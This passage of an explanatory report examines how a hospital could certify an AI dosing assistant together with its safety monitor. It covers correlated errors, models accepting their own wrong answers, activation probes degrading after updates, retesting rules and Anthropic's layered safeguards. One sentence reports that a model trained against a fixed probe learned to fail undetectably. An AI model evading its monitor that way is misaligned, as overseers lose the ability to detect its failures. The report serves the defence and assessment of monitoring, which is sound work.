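The check finds some kinds of shared errors more often than others. For text answers with the usual threshold, it found between 71% and 98% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. Most of those errors came from the models' tendency to say yes. After the team adjusted the thresholds to remove this tendency, the check found between 30% and 78%. For mass-mean probes on BoolQ, it found only 5%. The team had trained these probes on both statements of each pair, which taught them to answer consistently even when wrong.

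The hospital could apply the check to live queries by asking both the assistant and a text monitor whether a dose is safe for the patient and, in a separate conversation, whether it is unsafe. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. But if both wrongly treat a full dose as normal for patients with failing kidneys, they will say that the dose is safe and deny that it is unsafe, and the check will find nothing. Finding many shared errors is therefore a good reason to reject a monitor, but finding few is no reason to approve it. The check also needs a pair of claims of which exactly one is true. "The dose is too high" and "the dose is too low" would not work, because both are false when the dose is right.

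The check also doesn't show which of the cases that two models agree on are errors. To find them, Gorbett and colleagues ranked the agreed claims by how unsure the less confident probe was. Of the most uncertain tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% of a random selection. They also trained a detector on both models' activations, but it did worse than this simple ranking on new datasets. Pharmacists with time to review only some of the accepted doses could start with those on which one of the models was least confident.

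### When one model checks what another has written

In Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, both models judged fixed claims that neither had written. A monitor, however, judges the assistant's own output, and the team notes that errors may be more correlated in that case. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning in the six models that could use it.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models checking one another's answers on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to science questions. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model is right on 60% of problems and 75% of the answers its checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

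Checking helped least when a model checked itself and generally helped most when the checker came from a different family. Checkers accepted wrong answers more often when their own answers were more similar to those of the model they were checking. Stronger models were better at checking models from other families but more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family.

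This supports changing families more strongly than the experiment with fixed claims does. One possible reason is that a fixed claim comes from neither model, while a model's answer reflects how it tends to approach the problem, and a similar checker may be prone to accept that approach. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on logic and mathematics, where checking an answer can be easier than finding it, than on factual questions, where the checker needs the same knowledge as the model it checks. Checking a dose involves both, since it requires some arithmetic and knowledge of how the drug behaves.

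The closest evidence to the hospital's case comes from medical images. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six models answer questions about medical images, then gave each model wrong answers from all six without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A checker that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would then accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

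Jin and colleagues also tried hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again. When the first answer was wrong, the second answer repeated the error or was compatible with it 79% of the time. It worked better to have the model name a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. This reduced how often models accepted wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that judged without seeing the proposed answer. Similarly, a dose monitor could look up the patient's latest kidney test before it sees the dose, instead of judging in general whether the dose seems right.

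A monitor can make the same mistakes as the model it checks, even if their designs differ. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two classifiers that return only probabilities with three language models that give reasons, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already marked. On the 84 errors about which the first classifier, Jev, was most confident, the language models gave the same wrong mark in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. For the second classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

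Some of these errors may be matters of taste, because the human markers had often disagreed about the same texts. The finding still matters for systems that let a cheap classifier decide the easy cases and send the uncertain ones to a language model. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated such systems and found that they saved money but added little accuracy. Systems that used the vendors' cheaper language models were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Those that used the more expensive models were at most 1.7 points more accurate than the best single judge from either price tier. The classifier's confident errors never reached the language model, which would have repeated most of them.

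These are among the newest models in any of the studies. Goel et al. and Kim et al. tested models from 2025 or earlier, and Kohli mostly did too. If errors keep becoming more alike as models improve, the older studies will underestimate how much current models' errors overlap.

### Which checker to buy

The joint failure formula gives a rough estimate of what the hospital would gain from each kind of purchase. The table uses the correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and between families. These would differ for another task, so only the comparison between the rows is informative.

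| Monitor | Miss rate | ρ | Joint failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the assistant | 5% | 0.36 | 831 |
| Different family | 5% | 0.26 | 614 |
| Same family, more accurate | 2.5% | 0.36 | 584 |
| Different family, more accurate | 2.5% | 0.26 | 429 |

Changing the model family helps about as much here as halving the miss rate, but even the last monitor leaves more than four times as many joint failures as the hospital's safety case allows.

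A monitor from a different model family is the better purchase if the current one uses the same model as the assistant or a close relative. Models are especially likely to overlook their own errors, and a replacement of similar quality may cost no more. A different family is also the better choice when the assistant and the monitor both have low error rates, because correlation then accounts for most of the cases where both fail. The hospital should ask which base model each product uses.

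A more accurate monitor is the better choice if the current one misses many unsafe doses of all kinds. A weaker model should not be chosen only because it is different. The gain in the table assumes that ρ stays the same when the miss rate falls, but it may not. If the new monitor catches more unsafe doses overall but none of those the old one missed when the assistant also failed, there will still be 831 joint failures, and ρ will rise to about 0.52.

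A checker's advertised accuracy is a poor guide to the errors it shares with a language model. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared the verdicts of 21 language models with those of people on three standard tests. On one test, correcting for chance agreement lowered the models' scores by 34 to 41 percentage points. One model ranked fifth on that test and twentieth on another. Raw agreement would exaggerate accuracy even more on the hospital's data, because a monitor that approved every dose would agree with the pharmacists on 99% of queries without catching any errors.

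Different training data is the better choice when the shared errors have a known cause in the data, such as old prescriptions that ignored kidney disease. There is little direct evidence for this. Gorbett and colleagues retrained the two probes in each pair on separate halves of the same data. The correlation fell by 0.04 for logistic probes but not for mass-mean probes, and false agreement did not change. Separate examples from one source evidently don't help much, so the hospital should look for data from other hospitals, labelled by other pharmacists who used current guidelines. It should also ask whether a language model produced any of the labels. The developers of the second classifier in Rao and Callison-Burch's study had labelled part of its training data with a model closely related to GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the judges that repeated the classifier's errors.

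The hospital may also be able to change how the monitor works. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports experiments in which language models translated descriptions of programs into formal specifications. When two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time if they were in the same formal language and 21.9% of the time if they were in different ones. On a second set of problems, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. A monitor that estimates the drug's concentration in the blood instead of judging the dose in milligrams might likewise share fewer errors with the system it checks, but it would still fail if the patient's recorded weight were wrong.

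Before buying, the hospital can ask each supplier for a trial and test every monitor on the same 200 unsafe doses its own assistant has produced. Suppose one monitor has an advertised miss rate of 3% and misses 52 of these doses, while another has an advertised rate of 6% and misses 40. If both block about the same share of safe doses, the second monitor is the better choice for this assistant, whichever model family that monitor comes from.

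## Testing the whole, and testing again after a change

The hospital used a simple form of *paired testing* when it tried two monitors on 200 unsafe doses from its own assistant. In paired testing, the tester runs the system without the monitor and records its failures, then replays the same cases with the monitor on and counts how many failures the monitor prevents. The share prevented is the monitor's coverage of that system.

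After a paired test, the hospital can safely multiply the assistant's rate of unsafe doses by the monitor's measured miss rate. The calculation needs no value for ρ, because the measured miss rate already includes the effect of any overlap between the two models' errors. The better monitor in that trial missed 40 of the 200 doses, or 20%. If the assistant gives an unsafe dose on 1% of queries, unsafe doses will reach doctors on 0.2% of queries, which is twice the safety case's limit of 0.1%. The monitor's advertised miss rate of 6% would have given 0.06%, which is within the limit.

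### How to replay a failure

Replaying is easy for the hospital if the monitor reads text. The tester stores each patient's record with the dose the assistant suggested, and later runs the monitor on both. If the monitor is a probe, the tester also has to run the stored text through the same version of the assistant to recreate the activations the probe reads.

A car is harder to test this way, because the monitor's braking changes what happens next. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian in the first run. In the second run, the monitor raises a false alarm a minute earlier and slows the car, so it arrives after the pedestrian has crossed. The monitor would be counted as preventing the crash, even though its alarm had nothing to do with the pedestrian.

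Terrosi and colleagues prevented this in their driving simulation by recording the starting conditions and every action of the machine-learned driver, which they call the controller, and repeating them exactly. During the replay, they logged the monitor's alarms but disabled its braking until two seconds before the recorded crash. They based the two seconds on the car's top speed of 50 km/h, the reaction time and the braking distance. They counted any earlier alarm as false.

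This method can show the monitor preventing crashes but never causing one. On a real road, though, a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. A tester therefore also needs ordinary runs with the monitor fully active, to find the harm it does. The hospital needs such runs too if the assistant suggests another dose after the monitor blocks one, because the stored case ends at the block and the new dose might also be unsafe.

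### A safer driver in a less safe car

Terrosi and colleagues used the method to find out whether training the controller further changes the coverage of an unchanged monitor. The controller was a single neural network that steered the car from its sensor data. The researchers saved it at five stages of training. The monitor was conventional software with its own laser scanner. It tracked obstacles across two successive scans, estimated their relative speed and braked if the car came too close to one.

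The team ran every controller through 2,400 scenarios, covering every combination of 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Normal traffic meant 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles in the simulated town. The other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. The table compares the controllers from stages 2 and 5, the two safest on their own.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, stage 2 → stage 5 | Monitor's coverage, stage 2 → stage 5 | Crashes per km with the monitor, stage 2 → stage 5 |
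|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice the vehicles, the later controller crashed 26% less often than the earlier one when each ran alone, but 18% more often when each ran with the monitor. The monitor had not changed, but it caught fewer of the crashes that remained. It had a separate sensor, which is good practice in the industry, but that did not prevent the decline. Its false alarm rate also depended on the controller, rising from 0.4% at stage 1 to 0.8% at stage 5 with twice the vehicles.

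An assessor who measured coverage at stage 2 and reused it for stage 5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the four traffic levels. The simulation produced 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

The evidence is stronger for the fall in coverage than for the rise in crashes. Coverage fell by 14 to 19 percentage points at every traffic level. But each figure in the table is based on at most 600 crashes, and with so few, an 18% difference could be chance. The car did worse with the later controller at all four traffic levels, so chance is a less likely explanation. But stage 2 was an unusually good match for this monitor. With the monitor on, the stage 5 car was safer than the cars from stages 1, 3 and 4 at every traffic level.

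Terrosi and colleagues don't expect their numbers to hold for real vehicles. Their car was immature, and even the last controller, driving alone, crashed about every two to three kilometres. The study shows that such reversals can happen, though not whether they are common or rare, so any assumption in a safety case that they won't happen needs evidence.

### When falling coverage does harm

Coverage can fall without the system becoming less safe. Suppose the hospital has found a better monitor, and the assistant gives 1,000 unsafe doses per 100,000 queries. Of these, 600 have a misplaced decimal point, and the monitor catches them all. The other 400 don't account for the patient's kidney disease, and the monitor catches 80% of them. Coverage is therefore 92%, and 80 unsafe doses reach doctors.

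An update that removes the decimal errors and changes nothing else leaves 400 unsafe doses. Coverage drops to 80%, but the same 80 doses reach doctors, so no patient is worse off. If the update also introduces 200 kidney errors, the assistant's developers can truthfully report 40% fewer unsafe doses, but 120 now reach doctors, up from 80 and over the limit of 100. A hospital that reused the old coverage of 92% would expect only 48.

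The combination can get worse only if the update adds failures that the monitor misses. The tester should therefore run the old and new versions on the same queries and examine the queries that only the new version gets wrong.

No extended version of the driving study seems to have appeared, and there is little direct evidence on learned monitors. The closest is the robot-arm experiment by Guan and colleagues, in which the learned judge also missed a larger share of one kind of failure after training, but fewer such failures went undetected overall. Both experiments show that a monitor's old coverage figure can be badly wrong after the system improves, but their results differ on whether the combination then becomes more dangerous.

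### Why separate tests are tempting

Testing the parts separately is attractive mainly because it takes far fewer trials. Suppose a system fails on a share p of demands. The chance that it gets through n demands without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. After a run with no failures, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance less than 5%. The upper limit on the failure rate is therefore the p for which (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so this limit is about 3/n.

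By this rule, 300 queries without an unsafe dose show that the assistant's failure rate is below 1%, and 60 unsafe doses without a miss show that the monitor's miss rate is below 5%. Multiplying the two gives 0.05%. To show 0.05% directly, the hospital would have to run 6,000 queries through both models without an unsafe dose reaching the doctor. Separate testing needs 360 trials, and the monitor's supplier can use the same 60 for every customer. If the assistant changes every month, its developers repeat only the 300 queries.

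The saving depends on the two models failing independently. If they don't, the 360 trials show only that unsafe doses get through on less than 1% of queries. More trials of the same kind would not show whether the models fail on the same queries. A smaller problem is that each test has a 5% chance of passing a model that is worse than its limit, so the two together give only about 90% confidence. Raising each test's confidence to 97.5% fixes this and needs only 443 trials in total.

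Real tests have to be larger than the rule suggests, because even a system that meets the requirement will sometimes fail. To show that unsafe doses reach doctors on fewer than one query in a thousand, the hospital needs 3,000 queries without a failure. But a combination that lets through an unsafe dose on one query in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would pass this test only 22% of the time. If the hospital instead runs 19,500 queries, it can accept up to 12 unsafe doses and still have 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand. The same combination would pass the longer test about 80% of the time.

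Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the whole combination after every change to the learned part, which they admit is far more work than assessing the parts separately. If a pharmacist needs a minute to mark each dose, 19,500 doses take 325 hours. A hospital that had to repeat this work for every update would soon stop either updating or testing.

### Changes that reopen the question

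#### Retraining the system

Updating the assistant can change which doses it gets wrong. If the monitor reads activations, an update can also make the monitor less reliable, because it was trained on the old version's activations.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this damage on 16 updates of public language models. For each, they trained a probe to recognize harmful prompts, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then updated the model without changing the probe. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for 18 results in all. In ten of these, the probe flagged at least twice as large a share of harmless prompts as before, and in the worst case the share rose from 1% to 15%.

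In one case the probe became too lenient. When version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct replaced version 0.1, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, with a drop from 0.978 to 0.973 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. The scores it gave to prompts had shifted but kept almost the same order, so the threshold was in the wrong place. A tester who checked only the ranking would have missed the drop in detection and approved the monitor.

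Some of these updates turned a raw model into a chat model, which is a bigger change than most product updates. Only three of the nine results that mostly involved models already trained to chat changed this much, although those tests also used different data.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that the ranking itself often got worse after fine-tuning. Across two open models, 43% to 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 on the same measure, and about one in seven became unusable. Probes for personal data were the most fragile, and probes related to refusals were the least. Compressing the model by storing its weights less precisely did little harm. The two studies' results may differ because Duan's probes read only the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim's averaged over many tokens.

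Duan sensibly recommends rechecking a probe after any fine-tuning. But both studies tested the probes on fixed prompts, so they measured whether a probe still detects the same things as before, not whether the updated model makes new mistakes that the probe misses. A monitor that passes this kind of check can still need a new paired test.

#### Changing the monitor or its threshold

A new version of the monitor may catch more unsafe doses overall but fewer of those from this assistant. The tester therefore needs new figures after changing the monitor, and also after changing its threshold. After an update to the assistant, developers may move the threshold to repair a probe. Shire and Kim did this with stored harmless prompts, and the false alarm rate returned to its target in all nine cases from the first half of their study. The repair needs no newly labelled data, but it restores only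 the false alarm rate, so the tester still has to measure how many failures the monitor catches at the new threshold.

#### New users, new data and new surroundings

Coverage can change even if neither model does. If the hospital starts using the assistant on its kidney ward, kidney errors, which the monitor misses more often than other errors, will make up a larger share of the unsafe doses. Coverage may also differ at another hospital if doctors there write shorter notes or use other abbreviations.

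Changes to the equipment also matter. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) simulated a vehicle with a learned controller and a conventional safety filter, which overrides the controller when an obstacle is within braking distance. The filter calculates that distance from the vehicle's mass and braking force. When the team weakened the brakes or made the vehicle heavier without updating these values in the filter, collisions occurred. Halving the braking force doubles the braking distance, so a filter with the old value intervenes too late. Updating the two values eliminated the collisions in every setting the team tried, and retraining the controller as well often made little difference.

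The hospital's equivalent could be a laboratory that starts reporting kidney function in different units. Nobody would call this a change to the AI system, and it would not appear in either developer's release notes. The hospital therefore has to watch for such changes itself.

#### Training the system on the monitor's verdicts

A system trained against its monitor may learn to fail in ways the monitor does not detect. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), this happened when a model was trained against a fixed probe.

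### What the law requires after a change

Under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements. A change to the intended purpose also counts. For systems that keep learning in use, changes are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

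The hospital's assistant does not learn between releases, so this last rule does not obviously cover it. But the definition of a substantial modification excludes changes planned in the original assessment, so a provider can argue that a planned retraining is not one either.

Whether an unplanned update needs a new assessment depends largely on whether it "affects compliance", and the provider is usually the first to judge that. Suppose an update cuts the number of unsafe doses by 40%. The provider may reasonably think that compliance has improved and that no new assessment is due. Only a paired test would show that more unsafe doses now get past the monitor, but the provider has decided that it does not need one. Medical device law offers some protection. For devices in the highest risk class, the notified body has to approve changes that could affect safety or performance, and it can ask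 for the test.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers agree on changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaced a December 2024 edition. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the earlier edition asked for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

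Once the FDA has authorized a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application. For devices with full premarket approval, the change must be consistent with the plan and the device must remain safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA's guidance also covers when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

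Neither the EU nor the US seems to have a general rule that a monitor must be retested when the AI system it monitors changes. In the EU, the monitor is retested if the change counts as a substantial modification and the monitor is part of the certified unit. In the US, it is retested if the manufacturer wrote the test into the plan, or if the change falls outside the plan and the FDA asks for the test when it reviews the new submission. If another company sells the monitor as a separate product, updating the AI system does not modify the monitor, and the monitor's approval stays as it was.

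The American approach is better suited to paired testing, because the manufacturer must commit to a validation method before it knows the result. The hospital's supplier could list "retrain the assistant on new prescriptions" as a planned change, with a paired test as the method and a fixed number of unsafe doses as the pass mark. A European provider can put the same test in its technical documentation. In either case, the assessor's one good opportunity to insist on the test is before approving the plan.

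Most makers of AI-enabled devices had no such plan when Dabek and colleagues studied them, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. More countries may adopt the idea, since RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalized principles for these plans. The American rules for products like the hospital's are unsettled. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

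### A retest rule for the hospital

The hospital can make retesting affordable by keeping the data from the first assessment. In that assessment, the assistant answers 19,500 queries drawn at random from real use, and pharmacists mark every dose as safe or unsafe. The hospital stores the patient records, the doses, the marks and the monitor's scores.

A pharmacist's mark applies to a particular dose for a particular patient, whichever version of the assistant suggested it. If an update gives the same dose as before for 90% of the stored queries, the marks for those doses remain valid. Pharmacists then have to mark only the other 1,950 doses, which takes about 33 hours instead of 325. If the monitor reads activations, it has to score all the doses again, but this takes only computing time.

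| Change | What the hospital reruns | What pharmacists mark |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold for the monitor | Nothing; it recounts the stored scores | Nothing |
| Monitor retrained or replaced | The monitor, on all stored doses | Nothing |
| Assistant retrained, compressed, given new instructions or moved to a new base model | Both models, on all stored queries | Doses that differ from the stored ones |
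| New ward, new group of users or new record format | Both models, on new queries from that setting | All doses |
| Assistant trained on the monitor's verdicts | Both models, on new queries that the training did not use | All doses |
| New treatment guideline | Nothing; it recounts the failures | Doses that the guideline affects |

The combination passes if no more than 12 unsafe doses in 19,500 get through and the monitor blocks no more than 2% of the safe doses. Without the limit on blocked doses, a supplier could pass by setting the threshold so low that the monitor stopped nearly everything. The pass mark does not include coverage, so an update that improves the assistant but lowers coverage may still be acceptable if few enough unsafe doses reach the doctor.

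Before the pharmacists start checking an updated assistant, the hospital should run the monitor on the stored safe doses. If the monitor used to block 2% of them and now blocks 4% or 1%, the update has probably affected it, and somebody should reset its threshold before the pharmacists begin. A normal result isn't enough to approve the update, because the assistant may have started to make new mistakes.

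The stored queries lose their value if developers see them, because the developers could then train either model on them. A supplier could also pass by luck after repeated attempts. A combination that fails on exactly one query in a thousand has about a 5% chance of passing, but if the supplier submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 40%. The hospital should therefore keep the queries to itself, limit the number of attempts and replace part of the collection every year with recent cases. The new cases also keep the collection in line with the patients the hospital treats.

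The explainer also needs retesting after a change to the assistant, because a reason that was true of the old version may be false of the new one. The assessor can repeat the tests that edit a patient's record. The trial with doctors usually needs repeating only if the explainer, its screen or the group of users changes, or if the assistant starts to make kinds of mistakes that the doctors in the trial never saw.

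None of this works if the supplier can replace the assistant's base model without notice. The contract should fix the version of each model and give the hospital time to test a new one. During testing, the old version can stay in use while the new one answers the same live queries without showing its doses to doctors. If the old version has to be withdrawn at once, for instance because of a security flaw, the hospital should assume that the monitor will catch none of the new version's mistakes and have a pharmacist check every dose until the paired test is finished.

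## Drawing up a certificate for the combination

The paired test gives the hospital the number of unsafe doses that reach doctors when both models run, a figure neither supplier could have produced alone. That figure now has to go into a certificate that a doctor or a regulator can rely on. *Towards Certification of Machine Learning-Based Distributed Systems* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) divides a certification into a property, a target that should have the property, and a way of collecting evidence. One of its examples is a small online service that cannot protect itself against breakdowns. Kubernetes, the software that runs the service, makes it reliable by keeping copies in several places. An assessor who examined only the service would have to refuse a certificate for reliability, so the target has to be the Kubernetes configuration.

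The hospital wants a certificate stating that unsafe doses reach doctors on fewer than one query in a thousand. Neither model has this property alone, so the certificate has to cover the combination. The evidence can come from one assessment or several.

### Arguments for each way to certify

Separate certification suits the way companies build and sell these products. A supplier can have a monitor assessed once and sell it to fifty hospitals. Assessors who know clinical pharmacology can examine the assistant, and assessors who know how to attack classifiers can examine the monitor. A small company with a good monitor can enter the market without asking any assistant's maker for help. If ten assistants and ten monitors are on sale and each changes four times a year, separate certification requires 80 reassessments a year. Certifying every pairing jointly requires 800, because each update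 affects ten pairings.

The savings from separate certification depend on a monitor's coverage carrying over from one assistant to another. The supplier could test the monitor on failures from many assistants and publish its average coverage. That is better than using a single collection of unsafe answers, but the average can be far off for any one pair of monitor and assistant, as the results of Gorbett and colleagues showed.

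Joint certification measures what the hospital needs to know. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, makes a similar case about the leading AI developers in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether a company's monitors cover every place where it uses the model.

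Besides the 800 reassessments, joint certification has less obvious drawbacks. A count of unsafe doses for the whole combination doesn't show which part to repair, and it can hide a weakness in the monitor that does no harm until the assistant changes. Joint certification also favors companies that sell both models, because they can update the two together without sharing secrets with another company. An independent monitor maker needs help from every assistant's maker, including competitors. If hospitals respond by buying bundles, they will more often get two models built on the same base, and such models tend to share more errors.

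In composite certification, the suppliers' assessors assess the AI system and the tool separately, once each, and a third assessor then measures only what depends on the pairing. The third assessor needs more detail about the earlier findings than suppliers like to release. Each assessor may also assume that another has dealt with a difficult point. Composite certification therefore depends heavily on the rules for handing over evidence, which other industries have already had to write.

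### Smart cards under the Common Criteria

A bank card contains a chip from one company and software from others. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, lets a card maker reuse the chip's evaluation instead of paying for it again with every new card.

1. A laboratory evaluates the chip alone. It attacks the chip with lasers and fine needles, for example, and measures its power use to look for leaked secrets. If the chip passes, a certification body certifies it.
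2. The laboratory writes a separate report for whoever evaluates products built on the chip. The report covers the exact configuration tested, the attacks tried and their results, and the weaknesses that the software must make up for. The chip maker also gives programmers security rules, such as repeating a sensitive check so that one laser pulse can't skip it.
3. The card's laboratory receives the report in confidence. It goes through everything the chip's evaluation assumed about its surroundings. Each assumption must be irrelevant to this card, be met by the card's design, or become a requirement on the card.
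4. The laboratory confirms that the card maker used the certified version of the chip and followed the rules.
5. It then tests and attacks the finished card, using the chip's report to decide where to aim.
6. A certification body certifies the card.

Under the European rules for these evaluations, the chip's report is normally valid for 18 months. If it is older than that when the card's laboratory submits its results, the chip's laboratory first has to check the chip against newer attacks, because attackers have improved even though the chip hasn't changed.

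This is the best precedent for the hospital because in step 5 the card's laboratory attacks the whole card instead of deducing its security from two certificates.

The scheme would still need changes for learned parts. A programmer can follow a rule about repeating a check, and an evaluator can find the repeated check in the code. The equivalent rule for a monitor might be "use only with assistants whose kidney errors are easy to spot", and nobody can confirm that by reading the assistant's code or weights. Smart-card evaluators also estimate how much time, skill and equipment an attack would take, but not how often two parts fail on the same ordinary case. Finally, a chip design stays fixed for years, while a supplier may replace a language model several times within 18 months.

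### Parts for a car that nobody has designed yet

For cars, ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a *safety element out of context*, a safety-related part made without a particular car in mind. The maker of a microcontroller, for example, doesn't know which brakes the chip will control, so its engineers assume some requirements. They might assume that another circuit will reset the chip within 10 milliseconds if it stops responding. They develop and test the chip on that basis and list the assumption in a safety manual. The company that builds the brakes must then check every assumption in the manual. If its reset circuit takes 50 milliseconds, it can change the circuit, ask for a different chip or show that the delay is harmless.

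A monitor's supplier could also write a manual listing its assumptions, such as adult patients, weights in kilograms and records in English. But the manual could include only assumptions that the developers know they have made, and a learned model may rely on features of its training data that nobody noticed. For example, a supplier who had tested Google's plain-average probe only on short prompts would have had no reason to list prompt length, and the buyer would have had no stated limit to check.

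### Modular safety cases

British avionics companies developed modular safety cases for aircraft computers that run many programs, so that changing one program would not mean redoing the safety argument for all the others. Each module of the safety case gives a guarantee and lists the assumptions it depends on. Engineers match every assumption to another module's guarantee or to a fact about the setting, and record the match in a contract. If a module changes but its guarantee stays the same, the rest of the safety case can stay as it is.

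The hospital's contract fails because the assistant's guarantee does not establish the monitor's assumption. The assistant's module guarantees that the assistant gives an unsafe dose in response to at most 1% of queries. The monitor's module guarantees that the monitor misses at most 5% of unsafe doses, assuming that they resemble those in the supplier's collection. The assistant's guarantee limits how often doses are unsafe but does not restrict what is wrong with them, so they may not resemble the doses in the collection.

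The assistant's developers could offer a more detailed guarantee, with separate limits for misplaced decimal points and for doses that ignore kidney disease, and the monitor's supplier could guarantee a miss rate for each. The contract would still assume that this assistant's kidney errors are no harder to spot than the ones the supplier tested. Dividing them into severe and mild kidney disease would raise the same doubt about each group. Eventually somebody has to run the monitor on the assistant's own errors, and the contract then depends on a measurement that a new version of either module can invalidate. The modular structure is still useful, because engineers can use it to tell which measurement to repeat after a change.

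Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, propose a structured safety argument that notified bodies could use as a basis for approving learned safety parts in machinery. They want an assessor to be able to examine each claim and its evidence in isolation. For a combination, that works only if one of the claims is about joint failures. Otherwise every claim can be true while the argument still misses those failures, as separate certification does. Locherer and colleagues also report that notified bodies have not yet accepted any concrete, systematic method for such assessments, so anyone designing a composite certificate for AI would have to develop one.

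### What Anthropic tests with and without safeguards

AI developers already sell combinations of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the current versions of Fable and Mythos are still one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Both have safeguards, but those on Mythos are more permissive, according to Mowshowitz's commentary on the test results, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). An assessment of the model alone would therefore not describe either product.

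Developers publish their test results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1, names the configuration tested in each section.

| Subject of the tests | What Anthropic tested |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and other catastrophic risks | Mythos 5.1 |
| Responses to harmful requests | Mythos 5.1, and the model on claude.ai with safety instructions added |
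| Misuse of agents and hidden malicious instructions | Mythos 5.1 |
| Political influence campaigns run by agents | A variant trained only to be helpful |
| Misaligned behavior | Mythos 5.1, with a separate section on the effect of switching to a fallback model |
| Resistance to misuse for cyberattacks | Fable 5.1's safeguards |
| General capabilities | Both products |

The card describes Mythos in one place as having more permissive safeguards and in another as having none. A certificate would need an exact list of the safeguards that were switched on.

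Testing the less protected product is a cautious way to look for dangerous abilities, because whatever Mythos cannot do, Fable probably cannot do either. It is less cautious for other kinds of failure. When a classifier in Fable 5 detected a risky topic, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. The product therefore contained at least a main model, classifiers and a fallback model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), the blogger paddo points out that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests of version 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Separate tests of the main model and the classifiers would have missed those failures. According to paddo, the safeguards also lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, by 5.1 points,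 although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5 extends the results of its agent tests from Mythos to Fable, and its summary gives no further argument for doing so. The finding about the fallback model shows why an assessor shouldn't accept that step without testing it. But Anthropic also investigated Fable 5's behavior with the safeguards on, so it did test the combination to some extent.

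The safeguards can also change faster than the model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 11 June it had changed how one safeguard responded to requests about developing advanced language models. The product then went off sale because of US export controls. It returned around 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the attack that prompted those controls in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The same weights had three sets of safeguards in about three weeks, so a certificate that named only the model would have stayed valid on paper throughout.

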